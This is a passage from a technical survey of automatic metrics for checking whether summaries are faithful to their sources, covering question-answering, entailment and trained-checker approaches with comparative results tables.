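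QAFactEval averaged 77.8% balanced accuracy on the test data, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval, and was slightly ahead of the best entailment metric. Fabbri and colleagues also ran both metrics on the annotations from the XSum study, where QuestEval had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the human judgements and QAFactEval had 0.29. The near-zero result that Maynez and colleagues found was therefore due mostly to their implementation, not the method.

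### Whether the questions locate the errors

Wang and colleagues present interpretability as an advantage of QAGS because its questions and answers should show which words of a summary are wrong and why. Scialom and colleagues make a similar claim for QuestEval. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this claim in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, using summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words.

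They treated each candidate answer as a prediction. If its question scored below a threshold, the metric had flagged that phrase as unsupported. They compared QuestEval (with questions from the summary only) and QAFactEval with two other methods. One was a trivial rule that flags nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns that do not occur in the source. The other was DAE, an entailment model that judges each grammatical link between words. The table gives F1 scores for finding the unsupported phrases, with 1 as a perfect score:

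| Method | XSum (Goyal and Durrett's annotations) | CNN/DailyMail (CLIFF dataset) | XSum (CLIFF dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words missing from the source | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The trivial rule did better than both question-based metrics on every dataset. These figures favour the two metrics because they exclude phrases for which either metric had no usable question. QAFactEval's filter removes about 30% of phrases. About a quarter of the unsupported words, many of them verbs and prepositions, are not in a noun phrase or name.

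The same metrics were much better at judging whole summaries, and on Goyal and Durrett's annotations both did this better than DAE and the trivial rule. Kamoi and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call inherited errors. A question about one part of a summary usually repeats other parts, which may be false. In their example, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but adds, without support, that this has gone on for 15 years. The question about the labels is "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A perfect answering model would find no answer in the source, so the metric would flag "matchbox labels", even though that phrase is correct. The summary does contain an error, so its low score would still be right.

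The rugby example has the same fault. The second question flags "Ryan Hall", but the article does say that Hall was sent to the sin-bin. The summary is wrong about where he was sent.

The generated questions often inherited errors from the summary. For unfaithful XSum summaries from CLIFF, 99% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one unsupported word, compared with 48% of QuestEval's shorter questions. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval correctly passed 93% of supported phrases when the question had no inherited errors, but only 65% when it had an extrinsic one. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, the figures were 65% and 64%. Inherited errors cannot be the only cause of QAFactEval's mistakes, because it wrongly flagged about a third of the supported phrases there even when the question had no such errors.

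Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but can be too vague. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. To find out whether better questions would help, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, with short, medium and long versions for each phrase. None of the three lengths located errors better than QAFactEval's own questions. Choosing the best version for each phrase did help, but that choice required already knowing where the errors were.

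This is strong evidence against using the scores to highlight errors automatically. A reader who relied on the flagged phrases would often correct the wrong words. The questions can still help a person, who can read "Joel Moon" beside "Kevin Sinfield" and see the mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues advise designers to use entailment instead of question answering. They point out that the questions that work best for judging whole summaries are long, and that each question and its answer together contain nearly everything in the summary sentence. Checking such a pair against the source is already a weak form of entailment, with the extra step of comparing answers, which can go wrong.

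Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, kept the questions but dropped the answering step. They split a text into question-answer pairs, each about one relation between a verb or event and something involved in it. A classifier or a person then decides whether the source entails each pair.

In one example, an article reports that a man had measles when he died, but that the cause of death was still unknown. The summary says that he "died of measles". The question-answer pairs include "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? From measles", which it does not. An earlier question-based method uses the question "Who died of measles?" and marks "a man" as wrong, although a man did die. Over the whole summary, one of that method's five questions passes, compared with seven of the twelve smaller pairs.

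The smaller question-answer pairs also better matched human judgements of which of two summaries was more consistent. When people labelled the question-answer pairs, the Spearman correlation with these judgements was 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the earlier question-based method. This test covered only 37 pairs of summaries, and the earlier method did at least as well on 16 pairs of biographies. Automatic labelling was less reliable, with even the best model tested, GPT-4o, reaching a balanced accuracy of only 75.7% on question-answer pairs from news summaries.

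The question format seemed to help. When Cattan and colleagues rewrote the question-answer pairs as plain statements, such as "John ate something", the balanced accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 70.0% to 63.7% on the news summaries. A small language model did the rewriting, so some of the drop may come from poor rewriting.

### Question-based checking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method, but general language models have replaced the specialised question generators and answering models. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes-or-no questions from a summary and answer them from both the summary and the article. A "yes" from one text and a "no" from the other counts as an inconsistency, so the metric does not have to compare differently worded answers. The evaluation also measures how often the model's answer from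 the summary agrees with the answer it gave when it wrote the question. If the two often disagree, the questions or the answers are unreliable.

*PlainQAFact* (2025) adapts QAFactEval to plain-language summaries of medical research. These summaries often add explanations missing from the abstract, so GPT-4o first classifies each sentence by whether it includes such outside information. A language model also extracts the candidate answers, following QAFactEval's description of that step.

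The closest current relative of QuestEval is the metric that Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, built for long documents. A language model writes 4 to 10 question-answer pairs from the summary, including "how" and "why" questions, and then answers the questions from the source or reports that they are unanswerable. If sᵢ is the similarity between the two answers to question i, the consistency score for n questions is:

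consistency = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ, counting only answers with sᵢ > 0.6

The threshold prevents a partial match such as "Faisal Khan" from earning half a point. Another set of questions, drawn from the source, gives a coverage score. Nguyen and colleagues report the two scores separately rather than mixing support and coverage as QuestEval does.

They tested the metric on several datasets, including the summaries from the original QAGS study. The table gives Kendall's coefficients for consistency there, with answers compared by exact or partial word match unless stated otherwise:

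| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.173 | 0.182 |
| LongSumEval, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.278 | 0.102 |
| LongSumEval, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| The same, with answers compared by embeddings | 0.181 | 0.002 |

The larger model did clearly better than QuestEval on CNN/DailyMail but only slightly better on XSum, where the smaller model did worse than QuestEval. Comparing the answers by embeddings removed nearly all of the correlation on XSum, so the choice of comparison method can ruin the metric even when a language model does the other steps. On long government reports, none of the question-based metrics correlated significantly with human judgements of consistency. Both language models are small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

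Other current methods check statements directly. *TrueBrief* (2026) has GPT-4o split a summary into short statements and judge whether each one is faithful. The four automatic methods in the June 2026 comparison of summaries by humans, GPT-5.4 and other models also split summaries into claims. This approach avoids errors inherited from the questions and from comparing answers, but a statement can still combine a true part with a false one, as "the man died of measles" does.

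Some prompts for LLM judges also contain questions, but they are the same for every summary. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a judge scores each summary from 0 to 10 on a fixed list of questions about faithfulness. These questions serve as general marking criteria and don't test particular facts in the summary.

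## SummaC and the metrics that test whether the source entails the summary

Entailment metrics score a summary by the probability, according to an NLI model, that the source entails it. One such metric outperformed ROUGE and question answering in the XSum study, but other early attempts performed poorly. Laban and colleagues built SummaC after identifying what they thought had gone wrong.

### Early failures

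A summariser can produce many candidate summaries of one article, so a good metric could improve its output by picking the most faithful candidate. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried this with five NLI models. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, they computed:

score(S) = (1/n) × Σ (highest P(d entails sⱼ) for any source sentence d)

For each summary sentence, the formula takes the highest entailment score from any source sentence, because one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these scores because every summary sentence needs support.

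Crowdworkers labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries. The table shows how often each method ranked an incorrect summary first.

| Ranking by | Incorrect summary in first place |
|---|---|
| The summariser itself | 42.1% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% |
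| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

BERT, the most accurate of the five models on NLI itself, removed a third of the errors, but two of the older models added some. Falke and colleagues did not yet have the BERT model when they ran their final test on 100 new articles, so they used ESIM. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test is not good evidence that NLI does harm, though it is good evidence that ESIM did not help.

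The models also failed on single sentences. One article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection. According to one summary, the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT scored a correct alternative higher. Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on shared words and that their training texts differed too much from news.

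Off-the-shelf NLI models did no better on whole documents. Laban and colleagues cite a test in the paper on FactCC, a checker trained on artificial errors, where such models reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

### From a matrix of sentence pairs to a score

Laban and colleagues blamed a mismatch in length, because NLI models learn from pairs of sentences but researchers were applying them to whole articles. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* that the average premise in MNLI, a widely used training set, has 28 tokens. The average source in the SummaC datasets has 679.

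Laban and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both texts whole, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran the model on each pair of sentences:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
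| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC, called zero-shot because it needs no training of its own, averages the bottom row. The summary scores (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, it would score 0.985. The matrix also shows which sentence lowers the score.

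Averaging can hide an error in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. Schuster and colleagues tried taking the lowest sentence score instead. This worked better on four of the six SummaC datasets, but the overall gain was only 0.2 percentage points.

Taking the highest value in each column has another weakness, since one mistaken high score is enough to pass a sentence. The learned version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It first sorts the scores into bins of equal width and counts them. With five bins, the three columns become:

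- sentence 1: 2, 0, 1, 0, 1
- sentence 2: 3, 0, 0, 0, 1
- sentence 3: 4, 0, 0, 0, 0

A convolution layer then turns each list of counts into one number. In effect, this is a weighted sum, with the same weights for every summary sentence:

sentence score = Σ w_b × (number of source sentences in bin b)

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. The actual metric has 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, so there are only about 50 weights to learn. Laban and colleagues therefore needed only 10,000 training examples, which they took from FactCC's synthetic data.

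On the six datasets, the learned version averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy and the zero-shot version 72.1%. QuestEval reached 69.4%, and an MNLI model applied to whole documents reached 61.3%. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

The learned version beat the zero-shot version by 8 points on the XSum study's annotations but scored 5.7 points lower on the data from Falke and colleagues. All these figures depend on a threshold that Laban and colleagues chose separately for each dataset, using labelled examples. Someone with no labelled summaries of their own will probably get lower accuracy.

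### Whether splitting into sentences made the difference

The mismatch in length cannot explain why re-ranking failed, because Falke and colleagues had already compared single sentences. Their formula is the same as that of zero-shot SummaC. The main change between 2019 and 2021 was in the NLI models, as Laban and colleagues' own comparison shows:

| NLI model | Training data | Zero-shot | Learned |
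|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| BERT or similar, base size | SNLI | 66.6% | 64.0% |
| BERT or similar, base size | MNLI | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| BERT or similar, large | SNLI | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| BERT or similar, large | MNLI | 70.9% | 73.0% |
| BERT or similar, large | MNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 74.4% |

SNLI is Bowman and colleagues' corpus of photo captions, and MNLI covers ten genres of speech and writing. VitaminC pairs a claim with two very similar pieces of evidence from Wikipedia, only one of which supports it.

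Results on Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences improved in the same way. The original BERT model preferred the correct sentence in 64% of pairs, compared with 84% for people. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports 71% for another BERT model trained on MNLI. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) reports 82% for ELECTRA, a later model.

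Laban and colleagues also varied how they split the texts. These are the results for the zero-shot version:

| Unit of the source | Unit of the summary | MNLI only | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |
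| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts into sentences added 14 points when the model was trained on MNLI alone, but nothing when VitaminC was added to the training data. With both datasets, the best result came from comparing each summary sentence with the whole source. The mismatch was therefore real, but better training data removed most of its effect on articles of this length. VitaminC's premises are also short, at 43 tokens on average, so training on longer texts is unlikely to explain the change. Its near-identical pairs may instead reduce the model's reliance on shared words, the fault that Falke and colleagues suspected.

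Splitting the source still matters when it is too long for the model. Schuster and colleagues tested one set of premises longer than 512 tokens, the input limit of many models at the time, and raised the F1 score for entailment from 0.21 to 0.41 by judging each source sentence separately.

### Dependency arcs as a smaller unit

A sentence is sometimes too large a unit to check, because one wrong link between its parts can make it false even if the rest is correct. In another example from Falke and colleagues, a summary correctly reports that a birth is due in April but says Prince George will give birth, when the article says the duchess will.

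Goyal and Durrett's metric, DAE (dependency arc entailment), checks each grammatical link in the summary separately. A parser draws an arc between each word and the word it depends on, and labels the relation. In "George gives birth", for example, one arc marks "George" as the subject of "gives" and another marks "birth" as its object. The source entails an arc if it supports the relation between the two words. DAE treats neutral and contradicted arcs alike, since the source supports neither.

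An ELECTRA model processes the source and the sentence together and produces a vector for each word. For an arc a, DAE joins the vectors of its two words and its label into one vector r, from which a trained layer W computes the probability of entailment:

P(entailed | a) = softmax(W · r)

A sentence's score is the average of its arc scores. In principle, one unsupported arc makes the sentence unfaithful, but Goyal and Durrett found that using the lowest arc score instead gave unstable results.

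Labelling dependency arcs by hand would require annotators who understand grammatical relations, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from paraphrases. They labelled every arc in a good paraphrase as entailed, and arcs that appeared only in a paraphrasing model's lowest-ranked outputs as not entailed. When they labelled 100 sentence pairs themselves, they agreed with 82% of the automatic labels.

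On the 373 pairs, DAE ranked the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for ELECTRA on whole sentences, a difference of six pairs. In a fairer comparison, with both methods trained on the same number of examples from MNLI, the figures were 78.5% for DAE and 68.8% for ELECTRA.

DAE did much worse in Laban and colleagues' tests, averaging 64.2% balanced accuracy on the six datasets and 50.8% on the XSum study's annotations. It had learned from pairs of single sentences, so long sources may have reduced its accuracy, as they did for other NLI models. Arcs also do not mark negation, so DAE can detect a "not" added to a summary only through its effect on the word vectors.

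### When no single source sentence is enough

Smaller units in the summary do not help if the evidence is scattered across the source. Suppose a source contains these two sentences:

- "Anna Berg joined the firm in 2015."
- "She became its director three years later."

The summary "Anna Berg became the firm's director in 2018" is faithful, but the first source sentence does not mention the post, and the second contains neither her name nor a year. A metric that compares the summary with one source sentence at a time should therefore give it a low score against both and wrongly flag it as unfaithful.

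Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, give an example from XSum. A summary says that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the challenge in one sentence and the pilots' strike in the next, and never gives the number of flights. No single source sentence scored well against the whole summary sentence. When they split the summary sentence in two, the score for the legal challenge rose about twentyfold against the relevant source sentence, while the score for the cancellations stayed low. Splitting separated the supported claim from the unsupported one, although the supported claim still draws on two source sentences.

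Zhang and colleagues used word overlap to guess where each summary sentence came from, and estimate that 18% to 48% of summary sentences combine several source sentences, depending on the dataset. At least half of these draw on sentences too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window. In government reports 64% of them span 15 sentences or more, and in chemistry papers 71% do. Lebanoff and colleagues also found that summarisers risk making errors when they fuse sentences, so it matters most that a metric checks these sentences well.

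Long sources can also cause the opposite error. Suppose an NLI model wrongly reports entailment for 1% of unrelated sentence pairs, and that these mistakes are independent. An unsupported statement then has a 28% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one sentence in a 33-sentence source, about the length of a news article. With 195 sentences, the average for the scientific papers in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the chance is 86%.

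### Larger premises and retrieval

The simplest remedy is to use larger blocks of source text. Two-sentence blocks raised the score of the learned version of SummaC from 74.4% to 74.7%. But the blocks did not overlap, so a pronoun at the start of one block could still be separated from the name it refers to at the end of the previous block.

Schuster and colleagues' method, SENTLI, can combine sentences from anywhere in the source:

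1. An NLI model compares the summary sentence with each source sentence.
2. The program keeps the K source sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores.
3. It joins them into one premise and runs the NLI model again.

Including possible contradictions prevents one misleading match from determining the result. In a test on contracts averaging 80 sentences, the second run with K = 5 raised the average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.53.

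Pronouns remain a problem because step 2 still scores each sentence alone. "She became its director three years later" may score too low for the program to keep it. Schuster and colleagues suggest rewriting source sentences to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "She" with "Anna Berg". They did not test this, and they thought most sentences in their own material were self-contained enough.

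Zhang and colleagues' metric, INFUSE, varies the number of source sentences it uses to check each summary sentence. It ranks the source sentences by entailment in both directions, because one that supports only part of a summary sentence cannot entail it, but the summary sentence may entail the source sentence. INFUSE then adds source sentences to the premise one at a time and stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls. If that probability were 0.9 with one of the sentences about Anna Berg, 0.1 with both and 0.2 with a third sentence added, INFUSE would use two.

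The table reports results as AUC, the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A metric that assigned scores at random would get about 50.

| Metric | XSum | Scientific papers (arXiv) | Government reports | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source, in chunks | 72.8 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 58.7 |
| SummaC, learned | 67.8 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
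| SummaC, zero-shot | 70.3 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| SENTLI | 73.6 | 64.5 | 79.7 | 62.6 |
| INFUSE | 73.4 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 65.8 |
| INFUSE, split summary sentences | 73.2 | 73.9 | 80.1 | 66.1 |

A variable premise improved on zero-shot SummaC by only about two points on average. On XSum, where sources are short and summaries combine a lot of material, even the whole-source method beat both versions of SummaC.

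The learned version did worse on average than the zero-shot version, the reverse of the result on news. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its training did not carry over to other kinds of text. Source length may be part of the reason. The histogram contains raw counts, so a 195-sentence paper puts far more sentences into the low bins than the articles used to learn the weights.

None of the methods that Zhang and colleagues examined handled pronouns in the summary well. They all gave fairly high scores to summaries with a pronoun that referred to the wrong person or thing, or to nothing at all, although the data contained few such errors.

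### Long documents since 2025

Cutting a long source at arbitrary points can separate a statement from its context. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, instead used a parser that arranges a text as a tree of related passages, and cut the source at the tree's main branches. They tried this with AlignScore and MiniCheck, two checkers trained for the task, and also tested GPT-4o. The scores are again AUC:

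| Metric | Government reports | Scientific papers (arXiv) | Chemistry papers | Legal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 87.0 | 77.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| AlignScore, cut by structure | 86.7 | 79.5 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
| MiniCheck, sentence by sentence | 83.2 | 78.7 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| MiniCheck, cut by structure | 87.5 | 85.2 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| INFUSE | 84.4 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 67.8 | 61.5 | 67.7 |

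The new cuts helped MiniCheck on all four kinds of document, but AlignScore lost 14 points on legal opinions. That test had only 50 summaries, so the loss may be partly chance. Splitting the summary into sentences made a larger difference, raising MiniCheck's average across five tasks from 55.8 to 68.0. Even a checker trained for this purpose therefore had trouble with long hypotheses. Language models newer than GPT-4o may do better.

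Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, examined how adding neighbouring source sentences affects metric scores. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences, added up to two sentences on either side, and kept the highest score. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the extra context raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64, but it raised the average for SummaC's zero-shot version only from 0.36 to 0.39 and for its learned version from 0.33 to 0.34.

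Mujahid and colleagues had no human judgements to show whether higher scores were more accurate. Still, zero-shot SummaC gave expert-written summaries of science fiction stories an average of only 0.11 to 0.14, which suggests that it missed much of the support for them in the stories. The retrieval step may be partly responsible, since in Schuster and colleagues' test on contracts, similarity found relevant sentences less precisely than NLI scores did.

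Mujahid and colleagues also measured how broad each summary sentence was by averaging its similarity to all the sentences in the source. Broader sentences scored lower for the court judgments and, to a lesser extent, the stories. The researchers suggest that the evidence for such sentences is more scattered. For answers based on several computer science papers, broader sentences generally scored higher, perhaps because several papers made the same point and any one of them could support the sentence.

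Researchers still use SummaC on legal texts. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) uses the learned version to score English summaries of Indian court judgments. It also measures the share of names in each summary that appear in the judgment. The learned version was the weakest metric on government reports in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so its scores for long judgments need checking against human labels before researchers use them to claim that one summariser is more faithful than another.

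## FactCC, MiniCheck and checkers trained on constructed errors

NLI models learn from general pairs of sentences. A checker trained on sources paired with supported and unsupported summaries should suit the task better, but people have labelled too few such pairs. The XSum study produced 2,500 labelled summaries, while MNLI alone has 392,702 training pairs. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried crowdsourcing and found the labels too unreliable. They labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves, kept those for development and testing, and made their training data by automatically inserting errors into correct sentences.

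### FactCC's rules

The checker that Kryściński and colleagues trained is called FactCC. Each of its training examples starts with a sentence drawn at random from a CNN/DailyMail article, which the article must support because it contains it. Programs then edit the sentence. Suppose it is "Anna Berg said she would leave the firm in 2027", and the article also mentions Tom Lind and the year 2015:

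| Edit | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna Berg said she would leave the firm in 2027. | Consistent |
| Paraphrase | Anna Berg announced that she was going to leave the company in 2027. | Consistent |
| Name swap | Tom Lind said she would leave the firm in 2027. | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | Anna Berg said she would leave the firm in 2015. | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Anna Berg said he would leave the firm in 2027. | Inconsistent |
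| Negation | Anna Berg said she would not leave the firm in 2027. | Inconsistent |
| Noise | Anna Berg said said she would leave the firm in 2027. | Unchanged |

The paraphrases come from translating the sentence into another language and back. The new names and numbers come from the same article, so a checker cannot detect a swap just by looking for words missing from the article. The noise, which repeats or deletes words at random, should train the checker to ignore a summariser's clumsy wording.

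These edits produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train a BERT model that takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input. On 503 sentences from real summarisers, this model, FactCC, had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 51.5% for the same model trained on MNLI. The comparison may understate how well training on MNLI works, because the team removed its neutral pairs first. Most extrinsic hallucinations are neutral, so the MNLI model was trained on no examples like them.

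### Why rule-made errors differ from real ones

In one example from the FactCC study, a summariser wrote "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler" when the article said that Parler was the mother of a quadriplegic man. The summariser had merged two people from different sentences, whereas the rules that generate FactCC's training errors change one detail in a single sentence. Most of FactCC's mistakes were on errors that violate common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to write rules for.

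The edits also leave clues to the label in the sentence itself. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, trained a classifier on FactCC's sentences without the articles. It labelled 82% of them correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. The classifier could rely only on how plausible or well formed a sentence was. For example, "Anna Berg said he would leave" looks odd whatever the article contains. A checker can therefore do well on such training data without learning to compare a summary with its source.

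Training on FactCC's data also seems to make models treat copied wording as a sign that a summary is faithful. When Utama and colleagues tested a model trained on this data, it accepted most summaries that were nearly identical to parts of the source, and its balanced accuracy on them was close to 50%.

### Errors written by a model

Utama and colleagues had a language model write the errors instead. They took sentences from CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries, removed some of the phrases for actions and the people or things involved, and trained T5 to fill the gaps. For intrinsic errors, T5 learned to choose from a shuffled list of phrases that included the right ones. When generating training data for the checker, they removed the right phrases from the list, so T5 had to fill the gaps with wrong ones from the article. For extrinsic errors, they left out the right phrases during T5's training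 too, so it learned to invent plausible ones.

| Type | Reference sentence | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges. | Many of the children face federal fraud charges. |
| Extrinsic | The Alliance is pressing for action at the climate change conference. | The Alliance is planning to impose limits on emissions. |

The false versions are harder to recognise without the source. The classifier that labelled 82% of FactCC's sentences correctly got only 69% right here, where guessing would give 50%.

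Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples from either FactCC or Falsesum to MNLI and trained the same RoBERTa model on each mixture. On human-labelled sentences from the FactCC study, balanced accuracy was 73.9% with FactCC's data and 83.5% with Falsesum's. Falsesum's data also gave better results on three other test sets, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Leaving out the intrinsic errors lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.2. The test sets consist mainly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, in which intrinsic errors are more common.

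However, when Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the false versions, they found that only 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were actually unsupported by the source. In some of the others, T5 had guessed the missing phrase correctly. The method also assumes that every reference summary is faithful. That is mostly true of CNN/DailyMail, but most of XSum's references are unfaithful and would be wrongly labelled as faithful.

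### Real summaries labelled by a large model

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected errors that summarisers had made instead of constructing them. They trained five T5 models of different sizes on XSum, used them to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, and then used FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This produced about 1.4 million labelled summaries. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Specialists checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 89.

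In one of the articles, a sinkhole in a flooded part of Los Angeles nearly swallows a fire truck. FactCC's rules changed "firetruck" to "fire engine", which Gekhman and colleagues count as an error, although many readers would treat the two as synonyms. A real summariser described the sinking truck as "causing extensive flooding", which reverses the order of events, an error that no simple word swap would produce.

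Gekhman and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on these summaries and ANLI, an NLI dataset that people wrote to fool existing models. Its AUC averaged 87.8 on five sets of human-labelled summaries, compared with 82.7 when it was trained on ANLI alone. It also outperformed FLAN-PaLM, which had labelled the summaries used for training and scored 84.9. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model did better because it specialised in one task.

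They also compared the methods using 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles:

| Training data | AUC on CNN/DailyMail summaries | AUC on XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI and FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

All three methods improved the checker on CNN/DailyMail, but the data from FactCC and Falsesum made it worse on XSum. Falsesum's data caused the larger drop, even though its errors are more natural. The XSum test favours TrueTeacher in one respect, because its summarisers had been trained on XSum and so the checker had already seen summaries in that style, though not the test articles.

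Gekhman and colleagues tested the effects of better labels and real summaries separately. Training on Falsesum's data gave an average AUC of 80.8. Relabelling the same summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised this to 85.3. Using real summaries, with enough labels flipped to match Falsesum's labelling error rate, gave 85.5, and combining both changes gave 86.4. Much of Falsesum's weakness therefore came from wrong labels, which a strong language model can correct.

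### AlignScore and training on many tasks

AlignScore, also from 2023, is trained on existing datasets. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) lists the seven tasks they cover: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each example becomes a pair of texts with a label for how well the second agrees with the first. Depending on the task, the label is a yes or no, one of three classes, or a number from 0 to 1. The metric is a single RoBERTa model trained on about 4.7 million of these pairs.

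AlignScore scores a summary as zero-shot SummaC does, but compares each summary sentence with source chunks of roughly 350 tokens instead of single source sentences. It can therefore usually combine evidence from neighbouring sentences, but not evidence from different chunks.

### How MiniCheck builds an example

*MiniCheck* (2024) reports that AlignScore and other checkers still had difficulty when a sentence contained several facts or when its evidence was spread over several source sentences. Its developers built training examples that require both skills. One of them starts from a claim that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people:

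1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, the number of people staying there and the capacity of the stadium.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one gives the original figure of 1,500 and the other reports that renovations doubled it.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all four sentences but does not state the conclusions.
4. It writes more passages, each with one of the four sentences left out.
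5. A program pairs every passage with the whole claim and with each fact separately.

The labels then depend on what is missing from the passage:

| Passage | Over 5,000 people | Capacity of 3,000 | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| No renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| No number of people | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
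| No original capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

None of the passages contains the number 3,000, so a checker cannot find the answer by matching words. It also cannot judge the claim from its wording alone, because the same claim is supported in one case and unsupported in the others.

Leaving out a sentence does not always remove the support, since other sentences may imply the same thing. GPT-4 therefore checked the shortened passages, and the developers discarded the 53% that still supported the claim.

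A second method starts from real news articles, so the source text is more natural. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary are still supported. GPT-4 also checks these facts against the other two thirds of the article, which may give the same information in different words.

Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI and trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on all 35,000. Three of the developers also labelled 80 of the constructed examples by hand. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% from the second, so MiniCheck's constructed data was about as noisy as Falsesum's.

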